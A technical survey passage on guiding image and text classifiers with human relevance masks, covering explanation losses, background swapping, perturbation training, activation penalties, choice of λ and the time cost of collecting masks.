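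A network can reduce either loss without changing which features it relies on most. If it halves all its gradients, Ross and colleagues' penalty falls to a quarter, although the relative importance of the features is the same. The prediction loss limits this, since a network with very small gradients everywhere can't separate the classes. Rao and colleagues remove the loophole by dividing the saliency map A by its largest absolute value. Their version accepts a map from any attribution method:

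L_exp = Σ_d (1 − M_d) · Â_d², where Â = A / max|A|

### Losses that compare the whole map with the mask

The other common losses use a positive mask and take account of the saliency inside it. Three of those that Rao and colleagues tested use only positive saliency, A⁺. For the L1 and cross-entropy losses they divide it by its largest value to get Â⁺. With D features in total and |M| of them inside the mask, the losses are:

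L1: (1/D) · Σ_d |M_d − Â⁺_d|

Cross-entropy: −(1/|M|) · Σ_d M_d · log Â⁺_d

Energy: −(Σ_d M_d A⁺_d) / (Σ_d A⁺_d)

The L1 loss is the average distance between the map and the mask. The cross-entropy loss rises as saliency at marked features falls, and unmarked features don't affect it. The Energy loss is the negative of the share of positive saliency that falls inside the mask. Other researchers had already used this share to evaluate saliency maps, and Rao and colleagues turned it into a loss. They couldn't do the same with the overlap between a map and a box, because computing it requires splitting the map into salient and non-salient pixels, which isn't differentiable.

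Boyd and colleagues collected marks from people who were trying to tell real faces from computer-generated ones. They averaged and blurred the marks of everyone who had judged an image correctly, which gave a human map h with values between 0 and 1. They then scaled the network's map s to the same range and combined the squared distance with the prediction loss:

L = (1 − α) · ‖h − s‖² − α · log p(y)

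Here p(y) is the predicted probability of the right answer. Setting α = 0.5 weights both terms equally, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the usual form.

In text classification, many losses act on attention weights, which a network uses to decide how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. The network computes these weights in the forward pass, so training on them needs no second derivative. Nguyen and colleagues found that comparing the weights directly with a mask did not work. Attention weights add up to 1, so if an annotator marks five words, they cannot all have a weight of 1. Instead, they took the raw score of each word before the network makes the weights add up to 1, and converted it separately to a value b_i between 0 and 1. They then measured the Jaccard overlap between these values and the mask m:

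J = Σ_i b_i m_i / (Σ_i b_i + Σ_i m_i − Σ_i b_i m_i)

Nguyen and colleagues write the loss as J, the overlap between the map and the mask. J is highest when the two agree, so training has to minimise 1 − J or −J instead. They chose overlap because annotators mark only a few words, and the many unmarked words would dominate an ordinary loss.

Because the values b are separate from the attention weights, adding the same amount to every raw score changes b but not the weights. Suppose two marked words have raw scores of −2 and two unmarked words have raw scores of −6. J is then 0.12. Adding 4 to all four scores raises J to 0.79 without changing the attention weights. To the extent that a network can shift its scores this way, it can reduce part of the loss without changing its predictions.

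### A worked example

An example input has four features and the mask (1, 1, 0, 0), which marks the first two as relevant. A network's saliency map for this input is (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1), so the network relies mostly on the third feature, which is irrelevant.

The share of saliency inside the mask is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30, since the map adds up to 1. For the other losses, dividing the map by its largest value gives approximately (0.33, 0.17, 1, 0.17). They are then:

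- Squared penalty outside the mask: 1² + 0.17² = 1.03
- L1: (0.67 + 0.83 + 1 + 0.17) / 4 = 0.67
- Cross-entropy: −(log 0.33 + log 0.17) / 2 = 1.45

The table compares this map with three others. The Energy loss is the negative of the first figure in each row, so a higher share is better, while lower values are better in the other columns.

| Saliency map | Share inside mask | Squared penalty outside | L1 | Cross-entropy |
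|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.90 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the second map, 90% of the saliency is inside the mask, nearly all of it on one feature. The outside penalty is almost zero, but cross-entropy is still 1.04. The third map has the same share inside the mask, divided equally between the two relevant features. The Energy loss is the same for both maps. L1 and cross-entropy are much lower for the third, so training with either would still push a network with the second map to spread its saliency evenly over the mask. The outside penalty is slightly lower for the second map, because dividing by a larger peak makes the values outside the mask smaller.

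The weakness of cross-entropy is that a network could reach zero loss while still relying on a shortcut. In the fourth map, half the saliency is on irrelevant features, but the loss is zero because both relevant features have the highest value on the map.

The L1 loss pushes saliency to be even across the mask, but the features inside an object outline or box rarely matter equally. L1 rewards saliency on the piece of sofa inside a cat's box as much as on the cat's ears. In Rao and colleagues' tests on photographs, networks trained with L1 produced maps that filled the boxes, while those trained with the Energy loss produced maps concentrated on the objects inside. Cross-entropy changed the maps very little.

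Each of the two more successful losses did best on the measure most similar to it. The Energy loss gave the highest share of saliency inside the boxes, and L1 gave the largest overlap between the salient area and the box. The Energy loss is the better choice for coarse masks because it doesn't require saliency everywhere in the box. L1 makes more sense when an annotator has marked only features that matter. Like L1, squared distance and Jaccard overlap favour even saliency across the marked area if the mask contains only ones and zeros. The human maps in *CYBORG* contain intermediate values, so the loss favours more saliency where more people agreed.

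Researchers still combine the two kinds of loss. *CAMAL* (2026) uses one term to increase attention inside the mask and another to suppress it outside, and notes that recent methods typically include only the suppression term.

### The experiments of Ross and colleagues

The early evidence for explanation losses in neural networks came from small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. The digit test, now known as Decoy MNIST, added four-by-four-pixel squares to the images. In the training set, each square had a brightness of 255 − 25y, where y was the digit. The squares lowered test accuracy from 96% to 55%, and Ross and colleagues' penalty restored it.

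Other groups have repeated this test with convolutional networks, which are better suited to images. Without a penalty, the squares reduced accuracy to 60.1% in Rieger and colleagues' version and 78.9% in Friedrich and colleagues'. The penalty on input gradients removed this harm in both, raising accuracy to 99.0% and 98.8% respectively.

Ross and colleagues made a second dataset, Iris-Cancer, by joining two unrelated tables. Each of its 100 rows contained 30 measurements of a breast tumour and four of an iris flower, and both sets of measurements predicted the label. Average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on those four columns, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them. The penalty therefore works on tables as well as images, although deleting the four columns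 before training would have been simpler.

The third test used small coloured images that could be classified by either their four corners or their top row. Making the network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the training images. When the researchers included masked images in every batch, 50 masks were enough. With 50 masks among roughly 20,000 images, a random batch of 256 contains 0.64 masked images on average, and about half of all batches contain none. Random batching probably needs more masks because many updates would otherwise favour the corner rule with nothing to oppose them.

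Masks also reduced the number of labelled images the network needed. When the masks marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. When the masks marked only the corners as irrelevant, accuracy on small training sets fell. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn. With four possible colours, there are four ways for all the corners to match, but 24 ways for three pixels to differ.

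On skin images the penalty was less successful. Rieger and colleagues tested a large pretrained network on images without coloured patches and measured the AUC, the chance of ranking a random malignant image above a random benign one. It was 0.87 without any penalty, 0.75 with Ross and colleagues' penalty and 0.89 with CDEP. They concluded that penalising gradients makes it harder for a network to learn relevant features. However, memory limits had forced them to use batches of 16 images with a very low learning rate, and they could not try many settings. Friedrich and colleagues found that accuracy on similar data barely changed, from 88.4% to 88.1%. The large drop is therefore better evidence of the practical difficulty of double backpropagation in a big network than of a flaw in the penalty.

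### Choosing λ

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ by training with several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In Decoy MNIST, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on training images with squares, compared with 98% on the original digits. Validation images with the same squares would probably show a similar difference, so the network that relies on the squares would score highest and the comparison would favour λ = 0.

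Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the prediction loss and the explanation loss are about the same size. In their experiments this usually meant λ = 1,000. Test accuracy was highest in that range, and changing λ by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ, the prediction loss became negligible and the network did no better than guessing. The rule is useful because it doesn't require data without the shortcut, but the evidence for it comes from small networks.

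A value of λ that works for one loss is a poor guide to what will work for another. Rao and colleagues used values from 0.000005 to 0.00005 for their squared penalty outside the mask, and from 0.001 to 0.01 for L1. One reason for the difference is that the squared penalty sums over all the pixels (50,176 in a 224 × 224 image), while L1 averages over them. The choice of λ also depends on the number of masks. When only 1% of the images had boxes, Rao and colleagues multiplied λ for the Energy loss by 100, so that the few masks had about as much total influence as a full set.

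The balance can also change during training. Friedrich and colleagues trained a network on digits with squares for 50 rounds without a penalty, then switched the penalty on. The explanation loss rose sharply, and accuracy dropped before recovering to a high level. They suggest that more careful tuning would avoid the drop.

Researchers who use validation data have to check what those data contain. In the training images of Waterbirds-100, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water, but the test set mixes the backgrounds. The published validation set mixes them too, so tuning on it would reveal what the test set looks like. Rao and colleagues removed the images with mismatched backgrounds from the validation set and used a single value of λ. Simpson and colleagues tuned their settings by validation AUC. Compared with no penalty, their method raised test AUC by 0.7 to 2.7 points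 on scans of the liver, pancreas and heart, and lowered it by 2.8 points on scans of brain tumours. They designed the method partly to stop classifiers from using artefacts of particular hospitals. If the same hospitals supply the training and validation scans, using those artefacts will raise a classifier's validation AUC.

Choosing the λ that gives the best agreement with masks on validation data avoids that problem, but it selects for plausibility, and Akter and colleagues found that moving saliency onto brain tumours did not consistently improve fidelity. The better solution is a small validation set without the shortcut, such as skin images without patches. Anyone who draws negative masks already knows which shortcut to exclude, but positive masks can be drawn without knowing it, in which case there may be no way to tell which validation images are free of it.

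## Using the mask on inputs and hidden layers instead

An explanation loss can only correct what its attribution method detects. A mask can also be used without a saliency map, either to alter the training images or to choose which values inside the network to penalise.

### Training on the foreground or the background alone

Sufficiency adds a copy of each training image in which only the relevant part remains. Let M be a positive mask, and x_M the image after a program has replaced everything outside the mask with a neutral value. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, define the added loss as the ordinary prediction loss on that copy:

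L_suff = −log p(y | x_M)

The network has to find the right answer from the foreground alone, but it also trains on the full images, where it can still use the background. This training discourages a shortcut only indirectly, because the shortcut lowers the prediction loss by less once the network recognises the object.

Uncertainty uses the opposite copy, x_U, from which a program has removed the relevant part. The network should then have no reason to prefer any class:

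L_unc = KL(uniform, p(· | x_U))

The KL divergence is zero when every class has the same probability and rises as the network becomes more confident. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, also tried a uniform target but found that it removed shortcuts poorly. They had more success with the loss −log(1 − p(y | x_U)), which is low whenever the original class has a low probability, regardless of how the rest is divided among the other classes.

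That loss has a side effect when there are only two classes, as in the Waterbirds data, where 95% of the training birds appear against their usual habitat. A lake photo with the duck removed counts as "not a waterbird", which can only mean "landbird", so the network learns to associate water with landbirds. This may partly explain why accuracy rose from 76.1% to 85.6% on birds in the wrong habitat and fell from 98.4% to 95.2% on the rest.

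### Changing the background

Another option is to keep a background in the image but remove its connection with the label. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, shuffled the pixels outside the mask:

x_masked = M · x + (1 − M) · shuffle(x)

The program shuffles the pixels differently each time the network sees the image. This destroys shapes without changing the overall distribution of brightness or adding the same artefact to every image. Shuffling hides colours less well, since a bright green patch turns into scattered green dots.

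Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, exchange whole backgrounds between images. Their method has four steps:

1. People mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the object in a few hundred images.
2. A second network learns from these masks to find the object in every other training image.
3. An image generator fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
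4. A program resizes, rotates and moves each object at random, then pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

Waterbirds now appear on land as often as on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. The method works even when the original data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. Roder and Schweighofer removed every image of a bird in the wrong habitat from the Waterbirds training set and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. That accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training and 92.2% with swapped backgrounds.

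*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) alters only the features that a person has caught the model using wrongly. Its program, CAIPI, shows the person a prediction and the features that LIME rates as most important. If the prediction is right but some of those features are irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant ones. CAIPI then adds counterexamples to the training data, which are copies of the example with a marked feature randomised and the label unchanged. LIME doesn't need to be differentiable here, because it only helps the person find the mistake.

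A linear classifier with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b shows why this works. Suppose two counterexamples differ only in the irrelevant feature x₂, which is 0 in one and 5 in the other. A support vector machine requires both to score at least 1 in the direction of their label. If both score exactly 1, then 5w₂ = 0, so the classifier ignores x₂. If either scores more than 1, w₂ need not be 0, so in practice counterexamples only push w₂ towards zero.

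Teso and Kersting made counterexamples by randomising the squares planted in pictures of clothing. Adding one counterexample per training image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. They also suggest replacing a feature's value with one from another example of the same class, but this would work poorly against a shortcut, because other examples of the class usually contain it too.

### Why a gradient penalty acts only near the training data

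Suppose x₂ measures how much of a coloured patch is visible in a skin image, and every training image has either no patch (x₂ = 0) or a whole one (x₂ = 1). A network's score for "benign" includes the term 3x₂² − 2x₂³. The slope of this term is 6x₂ − 6x₂², which is zero at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so a gradient penalty at the training images is also zero. But the term still rises from 0 to 1 when the patch appears, so the penalty does not reduce the network's reliance on the patch.

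A counterexample changes x₂ from 1 to 0 and keeps the label. The prediction loss then applies at both ends of the curve, and the network can no longer gain from the difference between them. In general, a small change δ to an irrelevant feature changes the output by approximately

f′(x)δ + ½f″(x)δ² + …

A gradient penalty reduces only the first term, and the others become more important as δ grows.

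*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* demonstrates the problem on points in a plane, where only the horizontal coordinate should matter. After training with a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved between them. A strong penalty on the size of the weights straightened the boundary, but this penalty smooths the whole function, so it can also weaken the network's response to relevant features.

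The paper also proves a version of this for Gaussian processes, which fit smooth functions to data. Even if the slope along the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature changes the output by at least an amount proportional to r, which measures how quickly the function can vary. Training on altered inputs instead limits that change to at most an amount proportional to C · r, where C is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to one where training has achieved a low loss. Altered inputs can therefore lower this limit by reducing C, without making the function smoother.

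Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but extend it to a region around each training point. With N as the negative mask and ξ as a change of length at most κ, their explanation loss is:

L_exp = max over ξ of ‖N · ∇f(x + N · ξ)‖

In the patch example, a region with κ = 0.5 around either training value would include x₂ = 0.5, where the slope is 1.5, so the penalty would no longer be zero. If the largest gradient in the region is g, changing the irrelevant features within that region can change the output by at most gκ. Finding g exactly is impractical for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues sample random points, search for a large gradient step by step, or calculate an upper bound.

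### Training against perturbations

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* applies the prediction loss, instead of a gradient penalty, across the region:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ξ of ℓ(f(x + N · ξ), y)

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, and each element of ξ lies between −κ and κ. The network has to give the right answer even after the most damaging permitted change to the irrelevant features. The paper approximates that maximum in three ways:

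- Avg-Ex adds random noise to the irrelevant features and averages the loss over several samples.
- PGD-Ex repeatedly changes the irrelevant features in the direction that raises the loss, staying within the permitted range.
- IBP-Ex calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit could take, layer by layer. It then applies the loss to the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible scores for the others.

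IBP-Ex can't miss a damaging change, but in large networks its ranges become too wide to be useful. The paper recommends it only for networks with fewer than about four layers. PGD-Ex works on larger networks but may not find the worst change.

Ghitu and colleagues object that making the output robust leaves the higher-order terms uncontrolled, but the true maximum of the loss over the region already includes the effects of those terms. Their objection is stronger when the search misses the worst change or when that change lies outside the permitted range.

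Random noise becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. The paper's example is a regression with D irrelevant features that all equal the answer y, and one relevant feature that equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. If Avg-Ex adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the fitted weights are:

- 1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature
- K/(D + K) for the relevant feature

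With K = 10, the irrelevant features have half the total weight when D = 10 and 99% when D = 990. Independent noise cancels out when the model averages over many features, so a large background can remain a reliable cue even when every pixel in it is noisy. The paper therefore combines perturbations with a gradient penalty. This combination did better than either method alone when half of each image was irrelevant.

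### Matching hidden activations

Viviano and colleagues' ActDiff compares what happens inside the network when it processes the full image and the masked one:

L = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ · ‖o_l(x_masked) − o_l(x)‖₂

Here o_l(x) is the list of values at layer l before the activation function. Viviano and colleagues used a layer near the end of an 18-layer network, where each image has been reduced to a short list of numbers. The penalty pushes the network to produce the same list with and without the original background. If the two lists match, later layers have no information about the background to use. This requires more than Sufficiency, which lets the network treat full and masked images differently as long as both answers are right.

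The network could also reduce the penalty by shrinking all the values at layer l, much as it can reduce a gradient penalty by shrinking all its gradients. The prediction loss limits this only partly, because later weights can grow to compensate.

The adversarial variant replaces the distance with a second network, called a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the hidden values of full images from those of masked images. The main network trains to classify correctly while making the discriminator fail. This constraint is looser than ActDiff's, which compares each image with its own masked copy. The discriminator can fail if the two sets of hidden values are similar overall, even if the hidden values for individual images still change with their backgrounds. In Viviano and colleagues' synthetic test, the adversarial variant was also much harder to train.

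### Penalising activations

Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, penalise hidden values at the position of the shortcut. This is possible because convolutional layers preserve the layout of an image, so a text tag in the corner of an X-ray produces activations in the same corner of each feature map. For each chosen layer l, they add up the feature maps to get a single map Aˡ and shrink the negative mask to the same size, Nˡ. With L layers, the loss is:

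L_exp = (1/L) · Σ_l ‖Nˡ · Aˡ‖₁

The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values. The loss pushes activations at the tag towards zero. Since a ReLU that outputs zero also has zero gradient, this reduces the input gradient at the tag too.

The method is fast because the activations are available after an ordinary forward pass. On an 18-layer network, Zhang and colleagues processed 36.7 batches per second with their penalty, compared with 38.5 without a penalty and 12.5 with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

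A tag's influence spreads with depth, which weakens this approach. After ten layers of filters three pixels wide, a single pixel can affect features up to ten positions away in each direction, even if the feature map is never shrunk. Zhang and colleagues widen the mask by only one pixel on each side, to avoid suppressing relevant features nearby. Information about the tag can therefore reach neighbouring positions outside the mask, although penalising several layers makes this harder.

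### Where altered inputs fail

Removing an object from an image can leave evidence of what it was, such as a hole in the shape of a bird. To avoid this, Chang and colleagues removed rectangles when they made images without a foreground, and Dembinsky and colleagues covered each object with a circle.

The network can also learn to use the replacement as a cue. Ying and colleagues worked with networks that receive a list of objects, each described by a vector, and replaced hidden objects with vectors of −1s. In computer-generated scenes, training with Uncertainty alone lowered the average predicted probability on irrelevant objects from 55% to 4%, but accuracy on the relevant objects alone fell from 48.8% to 10.8%. The network had probably learned to be uncertain whenever any object was missing. When they combined Uncertainty with Sufficiency and two explanation losses, accuracy was 76.7%.

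Chang and colleagues compared several ways to fill the space left by removing a bird from an image. Ordinary training gave 76.1% accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat. Filling the space with random noise lowered this to 73.2%, and shuffled pixels lowered it to 71.7%, but using an image generator raised it to 85.6%. A network can learn that noise means "not this class" without learning anything about water or land. Plain grey did better than noise, at 81.9%, although its results varied widely between runs, so how natural the fill looks is not the only thing that matters.

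How the hole left by a removed object is filled matters less when backgrounds are swapped. Roder and Schweighofer's image generator was only about 2 percentage points better than simple fills such as the average colour, probably because filled holes then appear behind objects of every class and so don't predict the label. However, swapping creates other artefacts, because a program that ignores perspective can put objects in implausible places, such as a duck halfway up a tree.

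Some labels, such as an enlarged heart, depend on how the foreground relates to its surroundings, so the foreground alone is not enough to predict them. For this diagnosis, Viviano and colleagues used a circular mask that removed the edges of the image and kept most of the chest.

Cutting an image with a mask cannot remove a cue that covers the whole image. Dembinsky and colleagues tinted entire pictures of clothing with a colour that depended on the class. A foreground-only copy still has the tint on the clothing, and Sufficiency helped less with this cue than with patches or backgrounds. Chang and colleagues suggest changing the cue itself, for example by recolouring images at random. This requires knowing what the shortcut is, but not a mask.

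## What masks cost to collect, and how few or how rough they can be

Most of these methods still need people to mark at least some of the training examples. The time this takes depends mainly on the kind of mark. Outlining an object in a photograph takes more than 30 times as long as clicking on it.

### Time per annotation

Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *What's the Point*, timed online workers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object. They give one second as the time needed to say whether one kind of object is present. Clicking on an object took a median of 2.4 seconds, and drawing a freehand squiggle on it took 10.9 seconds. For outlines they used a figure from COCO, a larger collection of photographs, whose workers took 22 hours to outline 1,000 objects, or 79 seconds each.

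The time needed to draw a bounding box depends on the method. In the protocol used for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the annotator drags a rectangle from one corner to the opposite one. The corners of a tight box usually lie outside the object, so the annotator has to guess where they are and then adjust the sides. *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation* (Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues, 2017) reports that this takes about 30 seconds per box. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2017) gives 25.5 seconds for drawing and 9 for checking. It reduced the total to 7 seconds by asking annotators to click on the highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points of the object instead. Object detectors trained on these boxes were as accurate as those trained on the original ones. *The Open Images Dataset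 V4* (2018), which used the four-click method on a large scale, for 90% of its boxes, reports an average of 7.4 seconds per box.

The table shows what each kind of mark would cost if every image had one object to mark and its label were already known.

| Mark | Seconds per object | Hours for 10,000 images | Minutes for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label for one class | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Click | 2.4 | 7 | 4 |
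| Box from four clicks | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| Freehand squiggle | 10.9 | 30 | 18 |
| Box by the ImageNet protocol, with checking | 34.5 | 96 | 58 |
| Outline | 79 | 219 | 132 |
| Outline merged from five people's work | 315 | 875 | 525 |

Real projects usually take longer than this. Several of the times are medians, which are little affected by a few very slow annotations, but the total time depends on the average. For the ImageNet protocol, Papadopoulos and colleagues report that the median rises to 55 seconds when it includes redrawing rejected boxes, and that the average is 117 seconds. At that average, 10,000 boxes would take 325 hours. Photographs also tend to contain several objects. Bearman and colleagues give an average of 2.8 per image for PASCAL VOC, and at that number, outlining every object in 10,000 images would take 614 hours, while boxing them with four clicks each would take 54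 hours.

These timings come from photographs of everyday things, and masks for text and medical images probably cost more. Someone has to read a text before marking it, and the film reviews used by Zaidan and colleagues had about eight and a half highlighted phrases each. If highlighting a phrase took as long as drawing a squiggle, 10,000 reviews would take 257 hours, plus reading time. A specialist has to outline medical scans. Even at the COCO rate of 79 seconds per outline, a radiologist would need 27 eight-hour days to draw one outline in each of 10,000 scans. Radiologists also disagree often enough that one opinion per scan may not be sufficient.

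This expense helps explain why expert masks are rare. In ChestX-ray14, for example, experts drew 984 boxes on less than 0.9% of the X-rays.

### Answering questions instead of drawing

Annotators can also build up a mask by answering questions about single points. In *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022), a program marks a point on a photograph and the annotator says whether it lies on a certain kind of object. Each answer takes 0.8 seconds. Because some answers are "no", collecting 50 labelled points per image takes 75 questions, or 60 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for outlining the objects. A segmentation network trained on the points reached 96% of the performance of one trained on complete masks. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) combines a box around each object with ten random points inside the box, which takes 16 seconds per object and gives 94% to 98% of the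 performance reached with complete masks.

Both results are for networks that output masks, so they don't directly show how well points would work in an explanation loss. There is reason to expect points to work well with Grad-CAM, because a ResNet-50's saliency map has only 49 cells for a standard image. Asking about one point in each cell would match the map's resolution, and answering all 49 questions would take 39 seconds. A box still takes less time, but the points would separate the object from the background inside the box.

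A program can also propose a box and ask a person to accept or reject it. Konyushkova and colleagues worked out when this saves time. Let t_V be the time to check a box, t_D the time to draw one, and p the probability that the person accepts the proposal. Checking first takes an expected time of

t_V + (1 − p) · t_D

because the person still has to draw a box after rejecting the proposal. This is less than t_D when p > t_V/t_D. Suppose a check takes 2 seconds. If drawing takes 25.5 seconds, a proposal is worth showing when it has more than an 8% chance of being right. If drawing takes 7 seconds, the chance has to be more than 29%. Faster drawing therefore makes automatic proposals less useful. When a detector makes several proposals, the best strategy is to show those above the threshold in order of probability, then ask for a drawing if the person rejects them all. In the tests of Konyushkova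 and colleagues, this kind of adaptive choice was faster than always drawing and faster than relying on checks alone.

### Games and eye tracking

In the online game ClickMe, people mark images for fun. A player paints over the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising its object, while a computer partner that sees only those parts tries to name it. Players do better when the partner succeeds quickly, so they have a reason to start with the most informative parts, such as an animal's face. The resulting masks are closer than outlines to showing what identifies the object. However, the game needs many players who can recognise the object, which rules out most medical images.

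Eye tracking can collect masks from specialists while they do their normal work. The radiologists in REFLACX, for example, produced gaze data without drawing anything. But eye tracking needs special equipment and careful experimental design to avoid noise and distraction, as Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoFocus-IL*. Gaze also leaves out what people notice from the corner of the eye. A driver may see a pedestrian without looking straight at them, and a mask made from the driver's gaze would then mark the pedestrian as irrelevant.

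### Masks from segmentation models

Segmentation models can now outline most everyday objects. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Meta's Segment Anything Model, which takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image. It takes 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 objects on a data-centre graphics processor, so 10,000 such images would take five minutes. On LVIS, a benchmark with a large vocabulary of objects, it scored 48.8 out of 100 for finding and outlining objects without training on that benchmark, compared with the previous best of 38.5.

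At that level of accuracy, many masks still need checking. When Meta built the training data for SAM 3, AI models proposed and checked masks, and people corrected the difficult cases. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) reports that this was about five times as fast as using people alone when the named object was absent, but only 36% faster when it was present, which is the usual case for a relevance mask.

SAM 3 is also weakest where human masks cost the most. According to Meta, it struggles with terms that need specialist knowledge, such as "platelet", especially in medical and scientific images. It adapts quickly after further training on a small number of annotated images, but experts have to annotate those images.

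A segmentation model finds the thing a person names, but the person still decides whether it is relevant. The model can save a lot of work when one decision covers a whole dataset. In the skin cancer data, someone could type "coloured sticker" and might get negative masks for thousands of images, but they would have to know about the coloured patches first. The phrase also has to be precise. Carion and colleagues give the example of "mirror", which may or may not include the frame.

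Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, tested masks from the first Segment Anything model, which cannot search for an object by name. They trained classifiers on four collections of photographs, with and without an explanation loss based on these masks:

| Source of masks | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
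| Segment Anything | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.9% | 78.8% | 99.86% | 80.1% |

The Segment Anything masks lowered accuracy on all four collections, although the paper's text says that external masks improved performance. They also did worse than masks that marked bright pixels as relevant, which carry no information about the object. This was partly because the model often outlined the wrong thing. In one example, the mask covered the surroundings of some dogs but not the dogs themselves. A newer model prompted with "dog" would probably avoid that mistake.

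### Masks learned with the classifier

Hong and colleagues propose another source of masks in their own method, ALIGN. A small second network, called the masker, learns to produce a mask M for each image while the classifier is training. No person draws or checks these masks. The masker tries to bring the following difference close to 1:

f_y(x · M) − f_y(x · (1 − M))

Here f_y is the classifier's probability for the right answer. The mask should keep whatever the classifier needs to give that answer, and the classifier should give that answer almost no probability when it sees only the rest of the image. Two further terms favour small masks and smooth ones. Training alternates between the masker and the classifier. The masker learns from the current classifier, and then an explanation loss pulls the classifier's Grad-CAM map towards the new mask.

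These masks mark what is enough for the classifier's prediction, which may be a shortcut. Suppose the skin classifier recognises benign images by their coloured patches alone. A mask that keeps only the patch then gives a probability of "benign" close to 1, and the rest of the image gives one close to 0. This is exactly the kind of mask the masker is trained to produce, and the explanation loss then rewards the classifier for relying on the patch. The sparsity term makes this worse, because it penalises a mask over a small patch less than one over a whole lesion.

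ALIGN was still the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 tests in which Hong and colleagues trained on one of the four photo collections and tested on another. In the other four tests, it was less accurate than ordinary training. For example, after training on SUN09, it scored 65.8% on Caltech101, compared with 73.4% for ordinary training. We would expect mixed results like these if the masks sometimes included cues that only worked in the original collection, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

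### Masks from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can be asked which objects matter. Gong and colleagues used one to train robots and simulated cars by imitation, where a network learns to choose the action that an expert chose in the same situation. Their masks come from four steps:

1. The vision-language model looks at 25 frames of a recording, then writes a summary of the task and a list of objects that might appear.
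2. An object detector looks for those objects in every frame, and a program tracks them from frame to frame.
3. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model receives the current frame, the summary and the expert's action. It chooses the objects that matter to that action.
4. A program puts a blurred spot on the centre of each chosen object. The object's positions in the previous four frames add fainter, wider spots.

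The training loss penalises activations outside the spots, much like the activation penalties of Zhang and colleagues. In a driving simulator, the masks raised the average driving score from 47.8 to 62.4 on the training routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. With a real robot arm, the network completed 28 of 40 attempts at two simple tasks, compared with 8 of 40 without masks. Half of the attempts had distracting objects in the background.

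AutoFocus-IL also scored higher than six methods that used human gaze. On the original driving data, it led the best of them by about two points, but its own scores had standard errors of 3.9 points on the training routes and 2.8 on the new ones. The result is good evidence that automatic masks can match gaze in this task, but weak evidence that they are better.

Without the spots from earlier frames, the scores were 49.8 and 16.0, only a little higher than with no masks at all. Gong and colleagues suggest that the older spots help when the detector briefly misses an object. The detector also couldn't find the robot's gripper, so they had to train another detector for it.

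Unlike a segmentation model, a vision-language model can judge that a pedestrian on the road matters to a driver and one on the pavement usually doesn't. This judgement relies on general knowledge from the model's training about what people consider relevant, and the procedure doesn't test whether the chosen object affected the expert's decision. The judgement can also become out of date, because the model is given only the first frame after the set of objects changes. If a pedestrian on the pavement then steps onto a crossing, the mask may continue to leave them out.

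### How few boxes are enough

Having people make fewer and rougher masks also reduces the cost. Rao and colleagues did the main study of this, using boxes from PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO. Each photograph can show several kinds of object, and the network has to name all of them. The mask for a class is the area covered by all the boxes around objects of that class. To save time, the researchers applied the explanation loss to only one randomly chosen class per image at each step.

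They recorded the share of saliency inside the boxes, its overlap with the boxes, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that falls when a network misses objects or names absent ones. For each combination of network, attribution method and loss, they tried three values of λ and kept every version that no other version beat on all three measures, so their results show a range of compromises between accuracy and plausibility.

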